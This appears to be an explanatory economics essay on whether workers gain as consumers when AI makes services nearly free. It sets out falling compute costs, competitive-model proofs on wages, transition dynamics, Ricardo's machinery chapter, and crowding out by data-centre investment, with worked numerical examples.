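# Near-free AI labour and workers as consumers: who gains when machines make services cheap

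## The argument that workers gain as buyers

AI labour is work that AI systems do, using robots where needed, that a person would otherwise be paid to do. It is near-free when running the AI costs a small fraction of what the person would charge. Translation, bookkeeping and routine programming are common examples. Once AI can do such work, people who sell it may lose pay and people who buy it may save money. Most adults both sell work and buy it. A translator, for example, also pays for software, accountancy and, through insurance or taxes, hospital paperwork. Workers gain overall if they save more as buyers than they lose in pay. Economists have argued over whether they do since David Ricardo, who first thought machinery was good for every class but changed his mind in 1821.

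### How fast running costs are falling

How close AI labour comes to free depends heavily on the cost of compute, the computing capacity that runs AI systems. In September 2026 David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated that this cost was falling 13-fold a year for a fixed level of ability. At that rate, a job that costs $1,300 to run today would cost $100 in a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, credits a 13-fold estimate to Emberson and Roodman, who tracked the cost of completing tasks across many models and settings since 2023.

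Other researchers find slower rates. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated the cost of running each model through whole tests in science, mathematics and programming. The price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025, although their programming sample was too small to rule out no fall. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, used sales records from a large online marketplace for AI models and found that the price of a fixed quality of AI fell 71% a year, or a little over threefold, from February 2024 to October 2026. Zhu's own index, which measures the price per token (the fragment of text by which companies meter use), falls only about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a wide margin of error. Zhu could not establish that the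 price per finished task fell, but that series covered only 14 of the 87 models behind the 13-fold estimate, too few to rule that estimate out.

The estimates differ mostly because the researchers measured different things. The high figures are for a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that can do the job. The low ones average over every model on sale, including some that few careful buyers would pick. The high figures are therefore more relevant to a firm that wants one fixed job done, though they probably overstate how much prices fall for real work. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that small, cheap models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on tests than their general ability warrants. The disagreement is more about how fast prices fall than about whether they fall. A tenfold fall takes about eleven months at Epoch AI's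 rate, under two years at the rate Zhang and colleagues found, and four and a half years at Zhu's.

Not all AI work is cheap today. Gundlach and colleagues found that while the cost of reaching any given score was falling, the cost of running the best model at the time rose between 3- and 18-fold a year, because the best models are larger and produce far more text on the way to an answer. Buyers also take much of the improvement as higher quality rather than lower prices. On the marketplace that Zhang and colleagues studied, the average price paid per token fell just 17% a year, since customers kept moving to more capable models. People can also still be cheaper than AI for big, difficult projects. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a measure from the research organisation METR called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI and a person give the same improvement for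 the same money. The AI is better value below that budget, and the person is better value above it.

AI labour becomes nearly free one job at a time. A new ability is often expensive at first and cheap soon after. Epoch AI gives the example of an AI that can rebuild the web interface of a complex economic model for $50,000. If the fastest cost reductions continued, the same job would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that.

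### The argument and the reply

The optimistic argument is short. Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, set out a version of it for machines in general, and for AI it comes to five premises:

1. AI lowers the cost of providing a service.
2. Competition between sellers lowers the price.
3. Buyers can then have everything they had before and still have money left over.
4. They spend that money on other things, which creates work.
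5. The people whom AI displaced can do that work.

If all five hold, workers as a group gain, because machines provide the service while the people who used to provide it make something else. The economists Caselli and Manning concede that the chain "might not be watertight", but they object to forecasts that only count the jobs machines could take. They note that such forecasts have often been right about particular occupations but wrong about the overall demand for labour.

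The fourth premise does not mean that lower prices add money to the economy. Every dollar a buyer saves on translation is a dollar that a translation seller no longer receives, so at first the saving only moves spending from one place to another. The country becomes richer when the former translators produce something that nobody was producing before. The argument therefore depends heavily on the fifth premise, because if displaced people stay idle, sellers lose as much as buyers save.

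The reply can take the same form:

1. A person sells one kind of work and buys many kinds of things.
2. When AI makes that one kind of work cheap, the person's pay can fall a long way while the cost of living falls only a little.
3. The work that buyers' new spending creates may pay less, or may take years of training.
4. The owners of the AI systems, or of some scarce material that the machines need, may keep the saving for themselves.

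Translators can lose badly even if workers gain on average. Caselli and Manning say that new technology in general may harm some groups even where the average wage rises. The objection that owners may keep the savings is more serious for the optimist, because then even workers who never competed with a machine, such as nurses, would gain nothing.

### What happens to one household

Real wage means what an hour's pay can buy: money pay divided by the price of a typical basket of purchases. A budget share is the fraction of a household's spending that goes to one kind of good or service. With these, the effect of cheap AI on a household that spends what it earns comes down to one line:

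> change in real income ≈ change in earnings − sum of (budget share × price change) + change in income from property or transfers

Each change in income is a percentage of the household's starting income. A price fall is a negative number, so subtracting it adds to real income. Property income includes rent, interest and dividends, and transfers include pensions and benefits.

Suppose services that AI can provide make up 15% of everyone's spending, and their price falls by 80%. (Both numbers are illustrative.) The cost of the same basket then falls by 12% (80% of 15%), from $100 to $88.

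A nurse whose pay has not changed can buy the old basket and keep $12 of every $100. The formula gives a gain of 12%, but it is an approximation that works best for small changes. The exact method divides the new income by the new cost of the basket, which gives 100 ÷ 88 = 1.136, a gain of about 14%.

A translator's pay falls by 40% because translation is among the services that became cheap. The same division gives 60 ÷ 88, or 0.68, so the translator is about 32% worse off. Cheaper services make up only a small part of the lost pay.

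In this example, the saving covers a pay cut of up to 12%. A translator who lost only 10% would earn less money but still be slightly better off. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) makes the same point with a shoemaker whom machines undercut. To make up for a 40% pay cut, however, the services whose price fell by 80% would have to account for half of the translator's spending.

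Buyers' actual gains have so far been much smaller than the nurse's. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the consumer surplus from generative AI in the United States, meaning the value users get beyond what they pay, was $172 billion a year by early 2026, up from $112 billion a year earlier. The 2026 figure is under 1% of American households' annual spending.

### From two households to a workforce

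The examples of the nurse and the translator don't show whether workers in general gain, but a small model economy can help. Suppose it has 100 workers who each earn $100. Of these, 85 are in the nurse's position, and the other 15 provide services that AI then takes over. Suppose also that wages were the whole cost of those services, and that the 15 find other work at $60.

Total pay falls from $10,000 to $9,400, so the average worker earns $94. Since the basket now costs $88, the average real wage rises by about 7%. Total income also equals total spending. Wages of $9,400 plus the $300 paid for AI make $9,700 of income. Buying everything that people bought before costs $8,800, and the remaining $900 equals what the 15 workers earn in their new jobs. The optimistic argument holds in this example, but those 15 of the 100 workers are still 32% poorer.

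In this example, the effect on the average worker depends on how much the 15 replaced workers go on to earn and how much the AI costs. If the 15 find no work at all, total pay is $8,500 and the average worker, counting those without jobs, is about 3% worse off. The average worker breaks even if the 15 earn a fifth of their old pay. They can earn that little because the AI is so cheap. If it cost half as much as the people it replaced, they would need to earn half their old pay.

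Suppose instead that the 15 do find work at $60 but competition is weak, so the cost of providing the services still falls by 80% while their price falls by only 20%. The old basket then costs $97. The nurse gains 3%, the translator loses 38%, and the average worker is 3% worse off, even with the same technology and the same new jobs as before. The rest of the cost saving goes to the owners of the AI. With these numbers, the price has to fall by at least 40%, half of the cost saving, for the average worker to break even.

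Labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits, can fall whether real wages rise or fall. It starts at 100% in this toy economy, which has no other property income. With strong competition, it falls to 97% while the average real wage rises by 7%. With weak competition, it falls to 89% and the average real wage also falls. A falling labour share alone is therefore poor evidence that workers are getting poorer. Caselli and Manning make the same distinction, noting that workers can be paid more on average while capital grows fast enough to increase its share of a larger national income.

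Transfers could spread the gain. With strong competition, each translator would need a payment of $28 to buy the old basket again, and would be worse off without it. Paying all 15 would cost each of the other 85 workers about $5, and those workers would still be about 8% better off than before AI. Caselli and Manning argue that taxing the workers who gain to pay those who lose could leave everyone ahead, but warn that this may be politically difficult, especially when winners and losers live in different countries.

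The outcome also depends on how long the loss lasts. Suppose the translator spends five years at the lower pay, then retrains and finds a new job at the old pay. The translator is then 14% better off than before AI, the same as the nurse. But the five years of lower pay cost about 1.6 years of the old income, and making that up at 14% a year takes nearly twelve more years, ignoring interest. A translator who was 30 when the price fell would be ahead by 47, while one who was 55 would have to work past 70 to recover the loss.

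## Why competitive models predict higher average wages

In the economy of 100 workers, the average worker's gain depended on assumptions about what displaced people go on to earn and how far prices fall. Caselli and Manning instead derive wages and prices from assumptions about how firms and savers behave. Their main finding, circulated in 2017 and published in 2019, is that new technology raises the average real wage under fairly ordinary assumptions, even if firms adopt it only to replace people.

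Their model has many kinds of worker and many goods. Households consume some of the goods, and firms use the rest as materials or as capital, meaning things that last for years, such as machines and buildings. A new technology makes at least one good cheaper to produce at existing wages and prices, and makes no good dearer. That covers both a drill that helps a miner and a robot that replaces one. The results rest on four assumptions:

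- Production has constant returns to scale, so doubling every input doubles output. The usual reason is that a firm can always build a second copy of a factory.
- Competition is perfect. The price of each good equals the cost of making it, and each worker or machine earns what it adds to output.
- The interest rate is constant, because savers will fund any amount of capital at the same return. Using a machine for a year costs a fixed percentage of its price, which covers interest and wear.
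- All consumers, rich or poor, divide their spending between goods in the same proportions, so one price index fits everyone.

People in the model also accept any wage above zero, so nobody stays unemployed unless their work has become worthless. The model therefore assumes much of the optimist's fifth premise, that displaced people can do other work. It then predicts what happens to pay once they do.

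### A machine that replaces three-quarters of the labour

Suppose an economy makes a single good, and producing $100 worth of it takes 4 hours of work and the use of $400 of capital for a year. Interest and wear come to 10% of the capital, or $40. That leaves $60 for the 4 hours of work, or a wage of $15 an hour.

An engineer then invents a method that needs only 1 hour of work but $700 of capital. At the old wage, a unit costs $15 + $70 = $85 to make, so a firm that switches makes a profit of $15 on every $100 of sales. Every firm wants to switch and expand. They can all get more capital at 10%, but the number of workers is fixed, so firms bid up the wage until the profit is gone. This happens at $30 an hour, because $30 + $70 = $100. The wage has doubled even though the new method uses a quarter of the labour per unit.

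*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) gives the general rule that, with constant returns, the wage equals labour's share of output multiplied by output per worker. Pay can therefore rise while labour's share falls, as in the economy of 100 workers. If an hour of work used to produce $25 of goods and now produces $100, and labour's share falls from 60% to 30%, the hourly wage doubles from $15 to $30.

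The displaced workers all end up making more of the same good, and total output quadruples. The example assumes there are buyers for this output.

Herbert Simon reached the same conclusion in a 1965 book, *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, which the economics blog Digitopoly rediscovered after Caselli and Manning's paper came out. Simon's equation has the same form as the sums above:

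> wage × labour per unit + cost of capital × capital per unit = price

If the product's price and the cost of capital stay the same, a production method that is cheaper at the old wage must raise wages. Simon wrote that better technology "can only produce a rising level of real wages" as long as the interest rate is constant.

### The proof, line by line

Caselli and Manning give a short proof that covers any production method, not just the two above. They assume one kind of worker and one good, which people can consume, use up as a material or keep as capital.

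1. Output depends on labour, materials, capital and technology: Y = F(L, X, K, θ). A higher θ means that the same inputs produce more.
2. Firms add materials until the last unit adds exactly its own cost, 1, to output. They add capital until the last unit adds exactly r + δ, where r is the interest rate and δ is the fraction of capital that wears out in a year.
3. With constant returns, paying every input what its last unit adds uses up all the output. Total wages are therefore whatever remains after firms have paid for materials and capital: wL = Y − X − (r + δ)K.
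4. Now let technology improve slightly. Output rises directly, and firms may also change how much material and capital they use. But by line 2, one more unit of either adds as much to output as it costs, so those changes cancel out.
5. Only the direct gain remains. Total wages rise by the extra output that the old inputs can now produce, and since L is fixed, the wage rises too.

The proof holds whether the technology helps workers or replaces them. It relies on a unit of capital earning r + δ both before and after the technology arrives. If capital earned more, savers would supply more of it until the return came back down. The supply of workers can't grow in the same way, so the gain goes to labour. Owners can still become much richer, but only by owning more capital.

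Constant returns matter most at line 3. If production also needs something that nobody can make more of, such as a rare mineral, nobody can build a second copy of the factory, and the mineral's owners share in what remains. Increasing returns, where bigger firms produce more cheaply, are less of a threat to the argument. Caselli and Manning show that their results still hold if new firms can enter freely and setting up a firm uses inputs in the same proportions as running it. Workers could lose if technology changes set-up costs and running costs differently. This is an obvious worry with AI companies, which spend heavily on training a model before they can sell its services.

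### When machines become dearer

With more than one good, capital can become more expensive relative to the things people consume, and owners can then gain at workers' expense. Caselli and Manning prove that the average real wage rises as long as investment goods, such as machines and buildings, do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Under that condition, the yearly charge for using an existing machine doesn't rise either, so its owner gets no more than before. Any additional machine must add at least as much to output as it costs to use. Workers get the rest of the gain. The average counts people without work as earning nothing, so it cannot rise just because low-paid people stop working.

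The published proof allows for a fall in the average wage, and Caselli and Manning construct an economy in which this happens. In a version with illustrative numbers, owners have 100 machines, which sell for $40 each. Workers use 80 of them to make consumer goods and 20 to make new machines. Interest is 5% a year. The economy produces $1,000 worth of consumer goods each year. After replacing worn-out machines, owners take $200 of that as interest, and workers get the other $800.

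A new technology then raises the output of consumer goods by 15%, to $1,150, by making machines much more useful in that industry and workers less useful. The price of a machine doubles to $80. Owners now take $400 from the same 100 machines, leaving $750 for workers. Workers who make machines earn twice as much ($240 in total, up from $120), while workers who make consumer goods earn 25% less ($510, down from $680).

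Caselli and Manning do not present their version as realistic. It requires a technology that does nothing to improve the making of machines, and workers who cannot move into that industry. They also note that, in most data, investment goods have been getting cheaper relative to consumer goods. This trend may not continue with AI. If AI lowers the price of consumer services faster than the price of data centres, power lines and buildings, the relative price of investment goods will rise. Average wages could still rise, because the condition is sufficient rather than necessary, but the proof would no longer guarantee it.

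### Who must gain

Even when the average wage falls, at least one kind of worker has to gain, as the machine-makers do in the example. Firms use labour and other goods to make the good whose price has risen most. None of those other goods has risen faster in price, and the new technology has not made production more costly. Some group's wage must therefore have risen at least as fast as that price, so that group can buy more than before.

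This result rules out the forecast that every worker will lose, but the group that gains could be small. Caselli and Manning say that most workers could lose, and that some might find no demand for their work even at a wage of zero.

The result becomes much stronger if people can move freely between occupations. Pay gaps then reflect only differences in training and in how unpleasant the work is. If a job that takes three more years of study has to pay 20% more to attract anyone, it still pays 20% more after the technology arrives. All wages therefore move together, and because at least one must rise, they all rise. Caselli and Manning think free movement is not a bad approximation over long periods, since the number of people in each occupation has changed enormously while relative wages have changed fairly little.

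But the evidence on relative wages is mostly about new generations choosing different occupations. A school-leaver can avoid becoming a translator much more easily than someone who has translated for thirty years can change occupation, so the assumption is much weaker for the people AI displaces than for their children.

### Compensating the losers

In the model, a government can compensate the losers by taxing only the winners' wages. The number of workers of each kind is fixed and they will work for any positive wage, so the tax does not change what anyone produces. Caselli and Manning conclude that a tax on robots is unnecessary. In the example with more expensive machines, though, total wages fall from $800 to $750, so restoring everyone's old pay would take money from the owners as well as any tax on wages.

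Real workers respond to taxes, which complicates the case for taxing only labour. A tax that takes most of the extra pay in growing occupations and gives it to people in shrinking ones weakens the main reason to switch to a growing occupation. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that a tax on AI itself becomes worthwhile once people in cognitive jobs start to consider switching to manual ones. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) warns that transfers may also weaken the incentive to retrain if they replace too much lost income, and suggests combining temporary payments with longer-term retraining. It also cites a 2022 finding by Guerreiro and colleagues that the best tax on robots falls to zero over time, as displaced workers retire and new ones choose their occupations knowing what machines can do.

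The case for compensation is strongest for people already in an occupation when it collapses. They had no chance to choose differently, and their number shrinks every year.

### The option of carrying on as before

The Yale economist Restrepo (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *We Won't be Missed*, without assuming that the interest rate is constant or that the economy has settled into a steady state. The paper models a world with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all economically valuable work if it has enough compute, and proves that total wages in that world are never lower than they were before AI.

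If 1% of the workforce moved to a zone without AI, it could run a copy of the pre-AI economy at one-hundredth of the size, assuming constant returns to scale. The group would need farmers, nurses, builders, translators and other workers in the same proportions as the whole country. If all workers together earned $10 trillion a year before AI, this group could produce $100 billion a year by itself.

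Suppose that in the AI economy the same 1% earned only $80 billion. In a competitive economy people earn what they add to output, so moving them to the zone would reduce the AI economy's output by $80 billion and add $100 billion in the zone, a net gain of $20 billion. But production in a competitive economy is already organised so that no such move can raise total output. The group must therefore earn at least $100 billion, and total wages must be at least $10 trillion.

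This holds even if nobody sets up the zone. If wages fell below the old level, a firm could profit by hiring a representative group of workers and running an old-fashioned economy with them, and other firms would copy it until wages recovered.

However, this argument does not rule out losses for some workers, such as translators. For example, 100 people might each earn $100 before AI, five of them as translators. If AI cuts the translators' real pay to $40, while cheap translation and other AI services raise everyone else's to $110, total real pay rises from $10,000 to $10,650, as Restrepo's result requires. The translators would prefer the old economy, but they could return to it only if the other 95 joined them and paid the old price for translation, which would leave each of those 95 people $10 worse off. A translator who withdrew alone would have no customers at the old price.

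The other 95 need to gain only about 3% each for the total to stay at $10,000 while the translators lose 60%. Restrepo's model includes such losses. If firms adopt AI as soon as it can do the last task that needed a particular skill, the wage for that skill must drop, because workers were paid partly for doing what no machine could.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, point out that the argument compares an economy with no automation to one with complete automation, so it leaves unclear whether workers gain by going from today's partial automation to full automation. In Restrepo's model, total wages can jump down along the way if new AI abilities arrive suddenly. For example, total wages could rise from $10 trillion to $15 trillion as AI takes over half of all work, then fall to $12 trillion when it can do the rest. This is consistent with the proof because wages end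 higher than they started, but workers would take a 20% pay cut in the second half.

Thompson and colleagues also doubt that constant returns would hold with only labour and compute as inputs, since materials, space and energy may limit output. Restrepo accepts that the argument fails if other resources are scarce, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. Thompson and colleagues add that Restrepo's assumption covers what people want as well as what firms can produce. As people become richer, they spend a larger share of their income on things such as healthcare, education and entertainment, so doubling every kind of work may not double what people get out of it.

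The doubt about today's starting point seems the more damaging one for policy, because any move to full automation would start from an economy that is already partly automated.

### The years in between

Caselli and Manning compare an economy's steady state under the old technology with its steady state under the new one. They do not model the transition between them.

In the example where the wage doubles from $15 to $30, the transition is painful. The new method needs $700 of capital for every hour of work, while the old one needed $100, so savers have to build up seven times as much capital before every worker can use the new method. Until then, firms use both methods. Both have to break even, and only one combination of wage and capital cost allows that.

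| | Old method only | Both methods in use | New method only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital per hour of work | $100 | between $100 and $700 | $700 |
| Yearly cost of capital | 10% | 12.5% | 10% |
| Hourly wage | $15 | $12.50 | $30 |

The wage first falls by a sixth and doubles only at the end. While capital is scarce, its owners can charge more for it. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) shows that, for a given technology, a higher return to capital goes with a lower wage.

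Berg, Buffie and Zanna's International Monetary Fund working paper, *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?* (2018), simulated how long such a period might last. In their model, workers spend everything they earn, while owners save and invest in robots, which compete with people, and in ordinary capital, which makes people more productive. In the long run the return on capital goes back to its old level and wages rise, for the same reason as in Caselli and Manning's proof.

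In one modelled scenario, robots become three times as productive, with most of the improvement coming in the first fifteen years, and firms can replace people with them fairly easily but not perfectly. The real wage eventually rises 24%, but it falls at first because owners move money out of ordinary capital and into robots, and it does not return to its starting level until year twenty. Over the whole period, with later years counting for less, workers lose the equivalent of about 1% of their initial consumption, while owners gain nearly 24%.

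The long-run wage gain in this scenario comes entirely from owners investing more in ordinary capital, meaning the things people work with. If that capital never grew, the wage would end up 11% lower instead of 24% higher.

The recovery took as little as 12 years in Berg and colleagues' most favourable cases and from 20 to more than 50 years in others. These figures are not forecasts, because they rest on a wide range of assumed values for how readily robots can replace people across the economy, which nobody had measured.

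Berg and colleagues also ran a version of their model in which robots replace only low-skilled workers. Skilled pay rises by 56–157% in the long run, while low-skilled pay falls by 26–56% and does not recover. This is compatible with Caselli and Manning, who predict a gain only for the average worker and for at least one group.

In Berg and colleagues' most pessimistic case, robots are perfect substitutes for people, and wages fall and stay below their original level permanently. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) explains that, with other capital held fixed, each extra unit of AI does the work of a certain number of people, so it lowers the wage as extra workers would. In Berg and colleagues' model other capital does grow, but owners keep adding robots along with it, and the economy never settles down. Caselli and Manning's comparison requires an economy that settles down,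 so it doesn't apply to this case, which they discuss only briefly. They say that if firms could make unlimited numbers of robots identical to people, labour would no longer be scarce, and an economy that did settle down would have zero wages and zero prices. They describe this as total abundance, and accept that a different model would be needed to show how people would live while the economy approached it.

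### Conditions that could fail

For the average real wage to rise, the models between them need most of the following to hold:

- Labour remains the main input that nobody can readily make more of. Otherwise the owners of land, energy or minerals may take the gain.
- Savers eventually fund the new machines at about the old rate of return.
- Markups do not rise. Constant markups do no harm to the result that at least one group gains.
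- Investment goods do not become dearer relative to consumer goods, or at least not by enough to cancel the gain.
- Displaced people take other work, and buyers want what they produce.
- Workers go on earning what they add to output. Thompson and colleagues worry that owners of AI could gain enough political power to change this.

For every worker to gain, people must also be able to change occupation easily, or the winners must compensate the losers. Households must buy roughly the same things, since someone who spends little on what AI makes cheap gains little from the lower prices. And for workers alive today to gain, the transition must end while they are still working.

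## When capital, land or energy is scarce

In the competitive models, labour was the only scarce input. If capital, land or energy is also scarce, its owners can take some or all of the gain from new technology.

### Ricardo on machinery

David Ricardo was optimistic about machines at first. When he testified before Parliament in 1819, he dismissed the fear that they would hurt workers, as the economist Paul Krugman recounts in *Technology, Capital and Skills* (2026). He thought labourers would earn the same money wages and pay less for goods. If a machine let the same number of people make four times as many stockings, and buyers only wanted twice as many, some stocking makers would lose their jobs. But the capital that had employed them would still exist, and its owners would use it to hire people to make something else.

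Ricardo withdrew part of this in "On Machinery", a chapter he added to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821. He still believed that landlords and capitalists gain from cheaper goods. But he now saw that the capital that had paid the labourers' wages might be gone, because their employer had spent it on a machine.

In his example, a capitalist who both farms and manufactures has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 is in food and other necessaries to support the workers for a year. In that year they produce £15,000 worth of new necessaries. The capitalist consumes £2,000 as profit and starts again with £13,000. Then one year he has half the workers build a machine instead.

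| | Before | While building | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages paid in the year | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Necessaries produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Buildings, tools and machine at the start of the year | £7,000 | £7,000 | £14,500 |
| Total capital at the start of the year | £20,000 | £20,000 | £20,000 |

Nobody suffers while workers build the machine, since the capitalist pays everyone as usual. But a year later there is only £7,500 worth of necessities, because half the workforce built the machine instead of producing them. After the capitalist takes his £2,000 profit, he has £5,500 left for wages and can support fewer than half as many workers as before. He is as rich as he was, and if the machine makes goods cheaper, his profit buys more.

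Ricardo did not want countries to discourage machinery, and he expected the harm to be limited. Inventions arrive gradually, so new machines mostly use newly saved capital rather than capital that already employs workers. Cheaper goods also let owners save more from the same income each year. If the capitalist in the example added £1,000 a year to the wage fund, the fund would return to £13,000 in seven and a half years. A country that refused machines would drive its capital abroad, where it would employ none of that country's workers. Even so, Ricardo expected the demand for labour to grow more slowly than capital, because an ever larger share of new capital would go into machines.

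### When the return on capital rises

Ricardo's capitalist took the cost of the machine out of wages because he had only £20,000. If other people had saved another £7,500 and lent it to him at the usual rate, he could have had both the machine and the old wage fund. Caselli and Manning assume a constant interest rate, which in effect means that such a loan is always available.

Caselli and Manning also work out what happens if borrowing becomes more expensive:

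> gain in total wages = gain in output − capital × rise in its return

Suppose an economy has an output of 100 and capital worth 300, and a new technology lets the existing workers and machines produce 3 more. If the return on capital rises from 5% to 6%, owners receive another 3 on their existing capital, and workers gain nothing. If the return rises by only half a percentage point, workers gain 1.5. If it rises by two points, they lose 3. Since capital is worth several times a year's output, a small rise in its return can leave workers with none of a fairly large gain in productivity.

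Caselli and Manning treat this as hypothetical. In most standard models, the interest rate depends on how fast the economy grows and how impatient people are, and they see no particular reason why new technology would make people more impatient. Their comparison holds growth at zero, so it leaves out the possibility that AI raises interest rates by speeding up growth.

Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, give a reason why the return could rise permanently even if nobody becomes more impatient. In their model, fortunes don't last. Owners lose everything in a failed business, for example, or die without leaving anything to their children. Whoever comes next has to start again from wages. For the economy to hold more capital relative to wages, people have to build up wealth faster, and they will do so only for a higher return:

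> return on wealth = discount rate + p × σ × capital's share of income

The discount rate measures impatience, p is the fraction of fortunes that disappear each year, and σ measures how reluctant people are to spend less now so they can spend more later. Capital's share is measured after subtracting depreciation. When machines take over work, capital's share rises, and the return rises with it. If p is zero, as in Caselli and Manning, the return never changes.

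Moll and colleagues added enough automation to the model to match the rise in capital's share of American income between 1980 and 2014, from 34.5% to 43%. In the model, machines did the automated work 30% more cheaply than people, which raised productivity by 2.5%. The return on wealth rose from 6.5% to 7.2%. Output grew by 11%, but the average wage was 3% lower in 2020 than before automation, and it remained 1% lower in the long run. When the return on wealth was held constant, the same automation raised wages in the long run.

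A rough calculation shows why wages fell. Suppose the yearly charge for using capital, including wear, rises 10%. Capital receives 34.5% of income, so payments to its owners rise by 3.45% of output. The technology provides only 2.5%, so the other 0.95% comes out of wages.

This result depends heavily on the machines being only a little cheaper than people. If they do the same work 80% more cheaply, as in the example of the nurse and the translator, productivity rises by at least 6.8%. In Moll and colleagues' formula, the return depends on capital's share, not on how much the machines save, so owners still take about 3.45%. That leaves enough to raise the average wage by about 5%. Scarce savings are therefore less of a danger to workers when AI is nearly free than when it is only slightly cheaper than they are, provided buyers benefit from the lower cost.

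Interest rates on government bonds fell for most of the period since 1980, but Moll and colleagues point out that investors also own shares and businesses. They estimate that the return on investors' wealth as a whole rose by between 0.5 and 2 percentage points.

In Berg, Buffie and Zanna's model, by contrast, the return on capital rises only for a time. In the scenario where wages take twenty years to recover, Berg and colleagues attribute much of the delay to the kind of diversion that worried Ricardo. While owners concentrate their investment on robots, the stock of ordinary capital shrinks by 4% in five years and does not pass its starting level until year fourteen.

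Whether wages fall at all in that model depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace one input with another when relative prices change. For wages to fall at first, robots must replace people about two and a half to three times as readily as ordinary capital replaces the work of people or robots. The more readily robots replace people, the further and longer wages fall, but the more they eventually gain. If robots are perfect substitutes for people, however, wages fall permanently by 13.4%.

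Apart from that case, the two models differ on whether the loss ever ends. Most of the difference depends on how readily savers respond to higher returns over several decades, which neither group measured.

### Land and energy

Ricardo also described a case in which more saving might not help workers. A farmer who employs a hundred men replaces fifty of them with horses, because the food those men eat would produce more if he fed it to horses. The farm's total output may rise, but horses eat what the land grows, so they compete with people for land as well as work. AI systems compete with people similarly, since data centres need electricity and sites that homes and other businesses could use.

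*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) distinguishes inputs that people can make more of, such as computers and robots, from those they can't, such as land. Human-level AI with advanced robots would move labour into the first group, and wages and computer prices might then fall relative to the prices of housing, energy and food. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, a fixed supply of minerals makes wages start to fall at a lower level of automation, because each newly automated task adds less to output when minerals limit production.

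Even if their pay holds up, households can lose out to the owners of a fixed factor, meaning an input other than labour whose supply cannot readily grow. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) argues that this depends on whether cheap goods free up money that people then use to outbid one another for things in fixed supply. The nurse in the earlier example spends $15 of every $100 on services that become 80% cheaper. If the nurse then buys five times as much, spending on those services stays at $15 and frees up no money to bid up rents. If the nurse buys the same amount as before, $12 is left over, which can go towards bidding up rents.

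Suppose every household has an extra $12 and wants to live in the same few districts, where nobody can build more homes. Rents could rise by the full $12. A nurse who paid $30 in rent would then pay $42 for the same flat and gain nothing from cheap AI. A nurse who owned the flat would keep the $12, and a landlord with fifty flats would collect an extra $600. In practice, expensive land encourages taller buildings, and some people would spend the money on other things, so rents would probably rise by less than $12.

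Scarce land also undermines Restrepo's proof that total wages cannot fall below their old level. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it did not, he argues, total income from sources other than compute would still rise. A group with 1% of the workers and 1% of the land could still produce 1% of the old output, so wages and land income together cannot fall below their old total.

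That total can rise even if some households lose a large share of their income. Suppose workers earned $10 trillion before AI and landowners earned $2 trillion. Under Restrepo's result, wages could fall to $7 trillion as long as land income rose to at least $5 trillion. If land income rose to $6 trillion, a household with an average share of both would go from $120 to $130 for every $100 it used to earn from work, while a household with no land would go from $100 to $70. Restrepo writes that "we own these other factors just as we own labor", but everyone is born with some labour to sell, and many people never own any land.

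### Crowding out by data centres

Krugman (2026) argues in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* that AI is already making capital scarcer for the rest of the American economy. He says that spending on AI is displacing investment in almost every other sector, especially house building and manufacturing. He expects this to slow wage growth and thinks it could conceivably make real wages fall, though he doubts it will cause mass unemployment.

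In *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?* (2026), Krugman compares how many jobs the same amount of capital supports in data centres and in the rest of the economy. He cites an estimate by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that a large data centre for training AI costs about $8.2 billion. It employs 50 to 150 people once running. Elsewhere in the economy there is about $700,000 of capital for each worker, so the same money would support more than 10,000 jobs. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the largest cloud companies to spend over $10 trillion on data centres through 2032. Krugman estimates that this capital will employ about ten million fewer people than it would have in other industries. Like Ricardo, he changed his mind, having still doubted in June that AI would do workers much harm. By October, the scale of the spending had persuaded him otherwise.

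One kind of investment usually crowds out another through interest rates. When an economy is near full employment, AI companies can borrow more only by offering lenders higher interest, and the higher rate makes other borrowers give up their plans. Krugman explains in *AI Versus Everything Else* (2026) that the higher rate hardly affects AI companies, because their chips lose value so fast that interest is a small part of the cost of owning them. For example, when interest is 6%, a chip that loses 25% of its value a year costs 31% of its price to own for a year. If interest rises to 7.3%, that cost goes up by about 4%, compared with 16% for a building that loses only 2% of its value a year.

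American interest rates have behaved much as this account predicts. The rate on a standard thirty-year mortgage rose from about 6% just before the war with Iran to almost 7.3% by early October 2026, which adds $431 a month to the payments on a $500,000 loan. Krugman (2026), in *Who Dropped the Bonds?*, thinks demand for funds from the AI boom is probably the biggest cause, although he believes the war triggered the rise and investors selling assets to reduce their debts added to it. Since the start of 2023, technology investment has risen as a share of the economy while all other investment has fallen. This fits crowding out, but other investment could have fallen for other reasons. Other investment rose during the technology boom of the 1990s, largely because money flowed in from abroad. Krugman finds no sign of such an inflow today.

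The figure of ten million jobs is harder to interpret. Krugman means that people will work with less capital and employers will pay them less, not that ten million people will be out of work. If about 160 million Americans work with $700,000 of capital each, they use $112 trillion, so losing $10 trillion would leave them with 9% less. Since capital receives about a third of income, pay would fall by roughly 3%, before counting anything AI adds.

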